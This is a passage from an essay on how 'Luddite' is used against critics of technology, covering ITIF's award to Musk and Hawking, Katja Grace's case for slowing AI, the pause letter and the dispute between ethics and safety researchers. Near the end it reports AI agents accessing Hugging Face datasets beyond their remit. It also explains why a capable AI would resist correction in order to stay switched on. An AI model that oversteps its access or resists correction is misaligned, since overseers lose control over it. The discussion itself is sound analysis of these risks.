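The term "Luddite fallacy" is unfair to the Luddites, though. The Nottingham knitters made no forecast about national employment, and the Yorkshire croppers' fear for their own jobs was a reasonable expectation about one trade. David Ricardo, the most respected economist of the period, did conclude in 1821 that machinery could harm workers as a class, but the fallacy is not named after him.

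In a 2013 lecture, which he published as *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (2014), former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers recalled two factions in the automation debate when he was a student at MIT in the early 1970s: "the stupid Luddite people", mostly outside economics departments, and "the smart progressive people". His teachers told him that the smart people were right. By 2013 he was no longer so sure, and he used a simple model to show why.

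In the usual model, output depends on capital and labour, and more capital makes each worker more productive, so wages rise. Summers let owners use part of their capital to replace workers instead:

Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour, and β is the share of capital put to ordinary use. Each unit of the remaining capital does the work of λ units of labour. Owners divide their capital so that an extra unit would earn the same in either use. Output rises because owners put capital to the new use only if it pays. But there is now more labour, human and mechanical, and less ordinary capital for it to work with, so wages fall and the owners' share of income grows. The model therefore shows that the economists' reply to the Luddite fallacy can be right about output and jobs while many workers still end up poorer, though it is not evidence that this has happened.

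The Grumpy Economist's blog post *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech* (2014) would have called the talk "neo-Luddite" if the word "did not have negative connotations". Summers, a Harvard economist who used an equation, was apparently treated with more care than a striking musician. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, has also called the label "unfair and inaccurate" for modern worriers, partly because they are well educated and the original Luddites were not.

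The "Luddite fallacy" is weaker as an argument about the future. Mother Jones (2013) accepted that the Luddites were wrong about jobs but called it "inexcusably lazy" to infer that the next wave of machines must be harmless too. In Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, Kenneth Rogoff agreed that his fellow economists' prediction had held up so far but asked how much longer it would.

Economists are also less united than their textbooks suggest. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) read all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that use the term "technological unemployment". They found a "surprising consensus" that technological change may cause unemployment, while the 43 recent textbooks they examined left the subject out. Economists who write about technological unemployment are probably more likely than others to believe in it. Küsters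 and Schneider also found that most definitions were vague about how long the unemployment must last and how many people it must affect. If a trade disappears and its workers find other jobs three years later, one economist can call this technological unemployment while another calls technological unemployment a fallacy.

### Neo-Luddites, the Unabomber and Bill Joy

In 1990 the American writer Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", an early attempt to take the name back. Glendinning wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies, along with genetic engineering, and replace them with smaller ones under local control. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale helped draft a manifesto for a "Second Luddite Congress", which met in a Quaker hall in Ohio in April 1996 and rejected violence. The insult fits these neo-Luddites, who wanted to get rid of whole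 technologies, much better than it fits the Nottingham knitters, who did not.

Their timing was also very unlucky. Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, whom the FBI called the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. His manifesto, which the Washington Post printed in 1995, called for a revolution against industrial technology. After that, anyone who wanted to discredit a critic of technology could compare them to Kaczynski.

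In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a passage about humans becoming dependent on machines, then revealed that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy agreed that Kaczynski was a Luddite, but wrote that saying so "does not dismiss his argument". Joy also assured readers that he was not a Luddite himself.

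Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but he thought these technologies might need little more than knowledge. They might also copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up research in the most dangerous areas.

The best replies addressed Joy's argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in whose book Joy had found the Kaczynski passage, answered that giving up whole fields would sacrifice cures and drive the research underground. He accepted narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that could reproduce in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, thought Joy had predicted how technology would develop without considering how society would respond. Their reassurance depended on the kind of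 public opposition that other people call Luddism. They noted that such opposition had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food.

No government adopted relinquishment. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law committing billions of dollars to nanotechnology research, one of the fields that worried Joy. But the law also required officials to consider societal concerns, including AI "which exceeds human capacity". Joy's essay may have contributed to that requirement, although Congress had heard from many other people by then.

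### What the insult keeps

According to Fortune (2023), people now use "Luddite" to mean either someone who is bad with technology, such as a person who can't work out how to send emojis, or someone who rejects it out of ignorance. The first meaning doesn't fit the original Luddites, who were knitters and croppers and made their living with complicated tools.

| | Luddites, 1811 to 1816 | "Luddite" as an insult |
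|---|---|---|
| Object of complaint | Low rates and shoddy goods in the Midlands, the shearing frame in Yorkshire | Technology in general, or whatever is new |
| Demands | Old rates, trained workers, rules on quality, removal of some machines | None that the speaker needs to mention |
| Means | Petitions, bargaining, threats, machine-breaking, a murder | Doubting, complaining, not buying |
| Social position | Skilled workers who were losing income and status | Anyone, from a grandparent to an economist |

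The modern meaning of "Luddite" includes the Luddites' opposition to machines and their defeat, but not their demands. Those demands matter most for judging the Luddites, because an employer or a parliament could have granted some of them without giving up the machines. The modern meaning also leaves out most of the violence, which makes the insult milder and so easier to use on a colleague.

### When resistance does harm

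Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard, made the best case against resistance in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He studied opposition to coffee, margarine, tractors and recorded music, including the years from 1942 to 1944 when James Petrillo's musicians' union refused to make records. Juma argued that people fear losing income, status or a way of life, and seldom fear novelty itself. The losses come early and fall on people who know they will lose, while the benefits come later and are spread thinly over everyone else. Only the losers therefore organise, so a society that simply listens to whoever objects will tend to delay useful innovations for too long.

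Genetically modified aubergine is a good test because neighbouring countries made opposite decisions about it. Scientists gave the plant a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to a caterpillar that ruins much of the South Asian crop. India's regulatory committee cleared it in October 2009, but four months later, after heated public meetings, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium that lasted well over a decade. Bangladesh approved the same modification in 2013. In a later randomised trial among Bangladeshi farmers, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues found that the modified plants raised yields by roughly half and that farmers used much less pesticide. Indian farmers kept spraying, and if opponents of the crop helped to cause that, they harmed people poorer than most of them.

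This is Snow's argument with better evidence, and technologists often make a looser version of it. Marc Tarpenning, a co-founder of Tesla, writes that "not all luddism is harmless" and blames much of it on misunderstanding. *Dream machine* (2026) presents alarm about AI in the arts as the latest round of a "highly predictable historical cycle", and recalls the critics who attacked Miles Davis for using electronic sounds.

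Lists like these leave out the cases where the doubters were right. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more safety data. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Someone who knew only that Kelsey and Ramesh had both delayed a new product could not have told which of them was wrong.

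The label also hides the details that would settle such a question. Ramesh objected that the safety tests were not independent enough and that several state governments opposed the crop. More independent tests would have answered the first objection, and the Bangladeshi trial partly answers doubts about the benefits. Calling him a Luddite answers neither, because it replaces a complaint about testing with a claim about his temperament. Ballan (2026), in *Who Gets to Be Called a Luddite?*, describes the same thing in an office, where someone questions a new system and a senior colleague says "Don't be such a Luddite". The objection has been "reclassified", and the meeting moves on. Juma's own explanation, that people resist because they expect to lose something, is a reason to find out what they expect to lose and whether they are right.

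Some people who use the word also offer evidence. David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, said on a podcast in 2026 that "AI is going to destroy jobs is a Luddite idea" and that events were disproving it daily. He applied the word to a claim that anyone can check. Most Americans don't seem to share his view. In a Pew survey reported in Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

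### Claiming the name

Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the Luddite uprising as a fight over who would control and gain from the new machines. Merchant calls himself a Luddite, and told NPR that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) draws on the book and calls for rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. It also calls for journalists to write "error" instead of "hallucination" when a chatbot gets something wrong. Brookings' donors include Google and Microsoft, which suggests that the name is less disreputable than it was in Kaczynski's day.

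Younger people have taken up the name for a different purpose. Teenagers in New York founded the Luddite Club for people who want to get away from smartphones and social media, and NPR reports that similar clubs are spreading on American campuses. In June 2026, anonymous activists in the city began the Summer of Ludd, a series of events without social media. Northeastern Global News noted that the Wall Street Journal had declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", and Salon published *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* in July 2026.

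Groups have reclaimed insults before. The Daily Mail coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, who later used it as the title of their newspaper. But the suffragettes shared a goal, while people who call themselves Luddites in 2026 may want either bargaining power over AI at work or to throw away their phones. The second group is close to what the insult describes. Even *In defense of real life* (Weinberg, 2026), which is sympathetic, calls the Summer of Ludd an "anti-tech fest".

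The reclaimed history is selective too. Brookings says the Luddites smashed industrial weaving machines because of who controlled them, not because they hated technology. That account fits the Nottingham knitters but not the croppers, and it omits that Luddites broke some frames because women were working them. Someone who adopts the name has to defend all of this, or explain which Luddites they mean, before discussing AI.

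*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* avoids the problem by comparing AI companies with the landowners who fenced off English common land, which makes the dispute about taking something that belonged to everyone. Its author sympathises with the Luddites but worries that their cause can look "parochial", the complaint of people whom economic history left behind. The enclosure comparison seems the better choice for persuading a doubtful audience. A person who says "I'm a Luddite, but let me explain" has accepted that the argument is about being for or against technology, and has to start by undoing that framing.

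Claiming the name probably does more for people who already agree with each other than for anyone else. It gives them a shared history and makes the insult hurt less, but there is little sign yet that it has changed what the word means to others. In May 2026, MarketWatch quoted a self-described futurist who had lost much of his hope about technology since the pandemic. Like Sokolsky in 1947, he first made clear that he was "certainly no Luddite". Dictionary.com uses the quotation as an example under *Luddite*.

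## The 2015 Luddite Award, and researchers' reluctance to ask for a slowdown

In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave its 2015 Luddite Award to Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, though it said they were not Luddites. ITIF is a Washington think tank that campaigns for innovation. A handful of technology companies provide most of its funding, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*. ITIF had given the previous year's main award to the American states that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers.

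### Ten nominees and a vote

ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its Luddite Award on 21 December and asked the public to pick the worst. Two concerned AI. One was "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and the other was campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that select their own targets. Four came from American states, where officials had limited automatic licence plate readers, banned red-light cameras, vetoed radio chips in driving licences and, in Wyoming, outlawed citizen science. The other four were the federal communications regulator, for its broadband rules; the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels; the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food; and Europe, China and others, for siding with taxi drivers against car-sharing.

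ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies" (Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*). Most of the nominees fit that definition because they had banned, limited or opposed a particular product. The AI alarmists fit it worst, since they were best known for an open letter calling for more research. When ITIF published the list, its president, Robert Atkinson, blamed opposition to innovation on "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology", which leaves out opponents who have found a real fault.

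After a month of voting, the AI alarmists won with 27%. That is well above the 10% each nominee would have received from an even split, but almost three-quarters of voters chose another nominee. ITIF did not give the number of voters in its announcement, and people who vote in a think tank's online poll are likely to be its followers.

ITIF was mainly worried about funding. Atkinson argued that frightening talk could discourage public and private investment in AI, and that society needed faster AI development to raise productivity and wages. Gizmodo quoted the full report, in which Atkinson warned that the "negative campaign" could "dry up funding for AI research", except for research on controlling AI. He also thought that fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away, and that this "should not be debatable".

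The worry about money fit 2015 poorly, because investment in AI was higher than ever and Musk had just helped start OpenAI with a promised billion dollars. It was still reasonable in principle, since Juma's history of innovation includes many cases in which fear delayed something useful.

### What the label did if it was false

When ITIF announced the result, Atkinson said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. But he accused them of giving "aid and comfort", a phrase used in the US Constitution's definition of treason, to a growing neo-Luddite impulse.

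Atkinson had therefore changed the accusation from opposing technology, as an ordinary Luddite does, to encouraging other people to oppose it. Musk and Hawking could not clear themselves by explaining what they wanted, because the charge was about how an audience might react. Being right would not have helped them either, because a correct warning about AI would frighten investors at least as much as a mistaken one, and could therefore count as more Luddite.

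Atkinson and the alarmists also agreed that safety research was worth doing, and seem to have disagreed mostly about what to say in public. In June 2015 Atkinson had chaired a panel on whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity, where, according to ITIF's own account, he agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions for future systems. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, telling the same panel that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'". In Gieryn's terms, Atkinson was protecting a field's resources, though he did not work in the field and many of the people he criticised did.

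Newspapers put the "Luddite" name in their headlines. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported the "Luddite of the Year" award in the headline and Atkinson's denial in the line below. Bolton also described the winners mainly as signatories of a letter against autonomous weapons, which was the subject of a separate nomination. A reader could easily have concluded that people who wanted safety research wanted a ban.

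There is little evidence that the award did more than that. An article attacking the award in ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, said ITIF's prizes had attracted little attention, and both AI and safety research continued to receive funding. Musk had given $10 million for safety research in 2015, and the Leverhulme Foundation later gave $15 million.

### Are nuclear safety engineers against electricity?

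Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied three days after the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda ITIF was attacking. They added that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". This is effective against the label but does little to support the warning, because people who advance technology can still be wrong about AI. It is also boundary-work, since it defends the warning by citing the eminence of the people who gave it.

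Their better argument was that safety research protects AI from a backlash. They cited the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in share prices involving automated trading, as the kind of local failure that could damage public confidence and slow research. They wrote that their goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation".

Critics of the award disagreed about whether ITIF should use the label at all. Gizmodo's writer thought ITIF had "gone too far" in applying it to people worried about AI, but said the last seven nominees "make sense". ACM Ubiquity said ITIF should drop the practice entirely. It agreed that some fears, such as those about vaccines, are bogus, but said the honest response is to show where they are wrong.

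Russell returned to the subject in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had compared fear of AI to weavers throwing their shoes into looms, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replied that this was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for saying that a fission reaction needs control, and asked, "Are nuclear safety engineers 'against electricity'?" He argued that nobody would build AI, or have any danger to discuss, if it had no potential benefits, and that those benefits will not come unless the danger is dealt with.

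The analogy works well against Zuckerberg, who had treated concern about AI failing as opposition to AI itself. It also fits what Russell and Tegmark were asking for in 2015. It fits Russell's 2019 position less well, because he wanted to replace the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it, rather than add a safety system to existing designs. He thought the standard model would fail at large scale. This is more like a nuclear engineer who says that every reactor under construction has the wrong design. Such an engineer isn't against electricity either, but is asking power companies to replace their designs, which is a very different request from adding a safety system.

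Nuclear engineers also know much more about their risks, because they can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often valves and pumps fail. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. He reasons that because extinction is so much worse, its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By that standard, he concludes, current AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples match a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century. The head of Google gave 10% when asked, and the head of Anthropic gave 25%, but those figures are opinions. Someone who thinks the true chance is one in a billion can accept Russell's standard and reject his conclusion.

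Russell also used the history of nuclear power to argue that accidents, rather than warnings, hold a technology back. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries gave up nuclear power or planned to. The capacity added each year between 1991 and 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl. ITIF could use the same history to argue its side, because the public reaction went far beyond the faulty reactors, and countries that closed sound ones lost a source of clean electricity. American orders for reactors had also collapsed in the mid-1970s, before any of these accidents, largely because of cost. The record supports Russell's claim that safety failures are bad for an industry, but it can't show that talking about danger is harmless.

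Safety advocates have their own dismissive names for opponents. Russell described much of the scepticism about AI risk as "denial" and suspected "tribalism". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts critics' arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", and distinguishes sceptics, who accept that there is some risk, from "AI Risk Denialists", who dismiss it. The distinction is useful, but critics who read this classification will see that it assumes they are wrong.

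### How safety research presented itself

A label can take a concern off the agenda without persuading anyone if people who hold the concern censor themselves to avoid being labeled. ACM Ubiquity cited as a precedent the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave from 1975 to 1988 for wasteful public spending, often on research. Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull believed the awards made researchers afraid of public humiliation and so less willing to take risks. Everyone else in a field can see what happens to the few people such an award names.

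Self-censorship is difficult to study because silence leaves no record, and people stay silent for other reasons too. The work that early safety researchers did publish was strikingly favourable to AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the agenda behind the 2015 open letter, opens with the "unprecedented benefits" that AI could bring and suggests that AI might end disease and poverty. More than 8,000 people signed the letter.

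Most of the agenda resembles ordinary engineering research. It covers how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to write the right specification, how to keep attackers out, and how people can keep control of a system once it is running. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy the instruction by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

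Russell and colleagues later turn to the possibility of machines that surpass people, and their claims about it are modest. They argue that the chance need only be more than negligible to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. One of their tests of a good policy is whether it can avoid stifling desirable technology. They also quote a warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless somebody can make them safe. Etzioni co-wrote that warning, and later compared worried people to shoe-throwing weavers.

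In June 2016, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and his colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which went further in the same direction. It dealt with accidents in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. This was a sensible approach, and it also made the subject respectable. Ten years later, Trump's allies treated Amodei, the paper's lead author, as the head of a doom movement.

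These researchers knew about the labels. The 2015 agenda mentions in its conclusion that people had called it "anti-AI", and firmly rejects the description. But their favourable tone towards AI may have been sincere. Russell had spent his career in AI, and Musk was funding more of it. In 2015 the systems they feared seemed decades away, so a person could want safety research and see no reason to ask for a slowdown.

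### Why colleagues would not discuss slowing down

By 2022 that explanation was weaker. In an essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI to a world where oil companies and environmental activists formed a single "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies building the technology, even though many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI until somebody knew how to control it.

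In December 2022, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, published the best-known account of this reluctance, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) wrote that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI. She said they were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She tentatively favored a slowdown, but asked only that people consider it. She also warned that she was describing only her own part of a large community.

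Grace lists ten arguments against slowing AI, then eight less respectable motives or habits of thought. Only one of the eighteen mentions Luddism. Grace writes that people who love what technology has done for humanity can find it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". A few others are also about appearances. Slowing AI made people think of sabotage or terrorism, seemed radical, and was almost taboo to discuss.

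Grace also quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The label worried Byrnes because it would come from the people who would have to put any safety method into practice, rather than from a think tank awarding a prize.

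Grace answered that opposing a technology that would probably kill everyone was about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She also objected to the word "defection", which her colleagues used for pressing AI researchers to slow down. In game theory, defecting means betraying a partner for one's own gain. Grace thought the word made caution sound dishonourable, even though many AI researchers saw a serious risk. The median researcher in one survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%.

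### Objections that had nothing to do with names

Most of the ten arguments did not depend on the Luddite label for their strength. Safety research might work better on systems close to the dangerous ones, so it could be wise to save any delay until such systems exist. Safety-minded people inside AI companies might make better choices than their replacements would. Advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, believed that if the careful companies stopped, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later.

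The most common objection was that slowing down would mean losing a race, usually to China. Grace tested this with a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build advanced AI, and a side that builds gives up one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if either side builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units. The average result for one side is as follows.

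| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

Building is always better when there is no risk of disaster, as in an ordinary arms race, and always worse when disaster is certain. Grace worked through the case where the risk, *p*, is 50%, in which each side does best by copying the other. The table implies that this holds for any risk between 45% and 90%, and that below 45% each side should build regardless of what its rival does.

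The median researcher's 5 to 10% is well below 45%, so on these numbers the people who feared a race were right. Grace warned that the numbers were invented, and the result depends heavily on one assumption, that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is a hundred times worse, a side that expects its rival to hold back should build only if the risk is below about 0.9%. But if it expects the rival to build anyway, it should still build at any risk below 90%, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the disaster. Whether to build therefore depends mostly on what the rival will do, and a person could be reluctant to ask for a slowdown because they doubt China would hold back, even if they don't care about being called a Luddite.

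The simple game assumes that a second builder adds no danger and that safety work protects nobody. Grace's fuller model lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the risk of doom from unsafe AI is 7%, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because the rival benefits from half of that work. Someone who doubts that a rival would use the work will reach a different conclusion.

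Grace's strongest evidence that societies can slow a technology down also shows why ITIF was afraid that they would. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

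### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would oversee. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

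More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it, and 27,565 had signed by early May. They included Musk, Russell, Tegmark and Soares. Russell had also advised on the text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter's tone was still similar to that of the 2015 letter. It promised a "flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer", and said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

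The institute now cited biologists as its precedent instead of the nuclear engineer. Biologists had halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them. This is a better comparison for people who want a temporary halt, and the field went on to flourish. But companies were not racing to sell the biologists' results. The institute thought that six months was too short for another country to catch up, and that AI companies would privately welcome a pause that also bound their competitors. No leading company paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company that same month.

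Russell and Tegmark had insisted in 2015 that they did not want to slow AI research, and "Luddite" was a poor description of their position then. By ITIF's definition they were now Luddites, at least about the largest models, and ITIF could fairly say that it had predicted fairly well what some of the researchers would later ask for. But in the seven years between, AI had progressed much faster than Atkinson's timeline of a century allowed for.

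Researchers' later change of mind is the best evidence about why they had been silent, although it does not settle the matter. They spoke up as the technology improved, even though the names were getting worse and "doomer" and "decel" were becoming common insults, so fear of names was probably not the main obstacle. Many safety researchers had also gone beyond keeping quiet and taken jobs at AI companies, which suggests that they thought it better to help build AI than to obstruct it. The reluctance probably came mostly from belief and strategy. Fear of the label played a smaller part, mainly because offending colleagues could harm friendships and jobs.

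It may have had more effect on whether people examined their beliefs. Grace found that colleagues seemed to move towards her view when she argued with them, which suggests that some had never looked closely at their reasons. People also still seem to hold back. Russell told NDTV in 2026 that the heads of AI companies other than Anthropic were much grimmer in private than in public. One had told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. This account is second-hand, and chief executives may hold back in public because of shareholders as well as fear of insults.

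AI ethics researchers objected to the pause letter for reasons of their own, but the letter made a slowdown something people could campaign for. In May 2023 PauseAI, a group founded by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In October 2025 Russell was among 800 people who called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and by February 2026 he was accusing large technology companies of gambling with the survival of the species (Bove, 2026). Amodei did not sign the call for a ban, but eleven months after it came out he asked for a slower pace.

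## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. Nine days later the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They thought it described the wrong dangers and would help the people who caused the real ones. They were also critics of the AI companies, and Gebru and Mitchell had both lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over the paper.

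The AI ethics and AI safety camps both want tighter control of AI companies, and opponents of such control often treat them as one group. But researchers in each camp have put a lot of effort into arguing that the other camp's experts are not experts on AI risk.

### The ethics camp's case

In *Stochastic Parrots*, the title phrase means a program that produces likely sequences of words without any grasp of what they mean. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". It urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It agrees with some proposals in the letter calling for an AI pause, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complains that "fearmongering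 and AI hype" overshadow them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023).

Their main argument was that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to believe that a chatbot has a mind. People who believe this will trust its answers too easily and, when it does harm, blame the machine instead of the company that built it. A warning about runaway AI can have both effects even if its author wants the company stopped. This argument is stronger than a general complaint about hype because it could be right even if superintelligent AI is possible.

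In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell called ignoring current harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", and said the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023). Tegmark told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention, and that citing a paper didn't mean its authors endorsed the letter.

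Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres went further in a 2024 paper about the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any mental task a person can. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* describes transhumanism, the hope of improving people through technology, as the "backbone" of the bundle. Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, connects the other ideas. Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that its prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI.

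The TESCREAL critique also offers an explanation of why the same circles include both people building AGI and people who fear it. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023), Torres said that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, and companies had then started building it. Now, Torres said, the longtermists were "freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". Musk's history gives this account some support, since he helped start OpenAI while warning that AI could be catastrophic.

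The critique is much weaker as a reason to ignore the warnings, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but ethics researchers still use correlations to find bias. Safety researchers also complain that the acronym treats people with very different views as a single movement. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on where the beliefs came from, and plenty of safety researchers would agree with it. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job but can't properly test one meant to do everything, because nobody can say in advance what correct behaviour would be in every setting.

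Writing in November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix mainly argue that talk of extinction serves as a sales pitch. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which newspapers and officials turn a marginal group into "folk devils". With AI, they argue, the people raising the alarm run the companies, and the folk devil is their own product. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises how powerful it is. The alarm may also lead to costly licensing rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't.

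In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI went onto the internet and accessed datasets at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like the odd behaviour of a machine. Their objection repeats the accountability argument of 2023, now supported by a real case.

The theory that warnings about AI are a sales pitch may explain why some executives issue them, but not why many people with nothing to sell do the same. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. It also mentions a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI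 whistleblowers alleged that the company's employment agreements discouraged staff from warning regulators. A company that wanted to advertise by frightening people would hardly need such agreements.

### The safety camp's case

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected what each camp says about the other and warned that much of it is stereotype. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of losing control of AI with insults such as "pseudo-religious" and "fetish" rather than sound reasons. Safety researchers also worry that working only on present harms may be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

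Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind that worry. A system can follow its instructions and still do what nobody wanted, like the robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research agenda. A capable AI system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, by staying switched on and acquiring resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve itself, it may become too capable for anyone to correct, in which case humanity probably gets only one chance to make it safe.

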